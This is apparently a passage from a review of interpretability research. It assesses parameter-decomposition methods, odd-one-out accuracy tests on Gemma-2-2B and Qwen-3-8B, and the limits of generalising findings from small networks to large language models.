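Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this is robust enough for explanations to combine. They argue that requiring perfect robustness may be too strict, because a search can exploit rare combinations of tiny effects that nobody would produce when studying or editing the model. That is reasonable, but the claim that explanations combine still lacks a direct test. One could test it by merging the parts needed for many pairs of ordinary inputs and measuring how much the outputs change.

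A post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on single weight matrices from larger models. They asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four on which one part was active and one from a different part. For VPD's parts, the model's accuracy was 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing.

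Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% and 57%. It learns the parts together with features of the activations and trains them to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the whole model's. They have also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small, but only single matrices of the larger models.

To get these results, they dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. In their tests, these requirements had mixed or negative effects. The parts are easier to interpret, but the method no longer enforces the condition that was supposed to let explanations combine. The odd-one-out test doesn't show whether the explanations would combine without it.

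### From small networks to large language models

Checking every input quickly becomes impossible as prompts get longer. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts and 127 trillion three-token prompts. Any global claim about a language model therefore needs either a proof that avoids running every prompt or a sample that represents the prompts of interest.

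Large models may not use the same algorithms as small ones either. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, represents months on a circle but does not use that circle for calendar arithmetic. The Clock is a good hypothesis to test in large models, but finding it in a small transformer is little evidence that a large one uses it.

Small networks are more useful for testing methods, though a method's failure on one is not always decisive, as with the J-lens on GPT-2. Success is also limited evidence, since the network Nanda and colleagues studied had one task and one main circuit, and they needed a lot of manual work to understand it.

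For proofs, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical error. The estimates would be much tighter if the unexplained errors were independent, as in the example with 100 random signs. Independence would need testing in language models, where the errors of at least one method, attribution patching, mostly did not cancel across heads.
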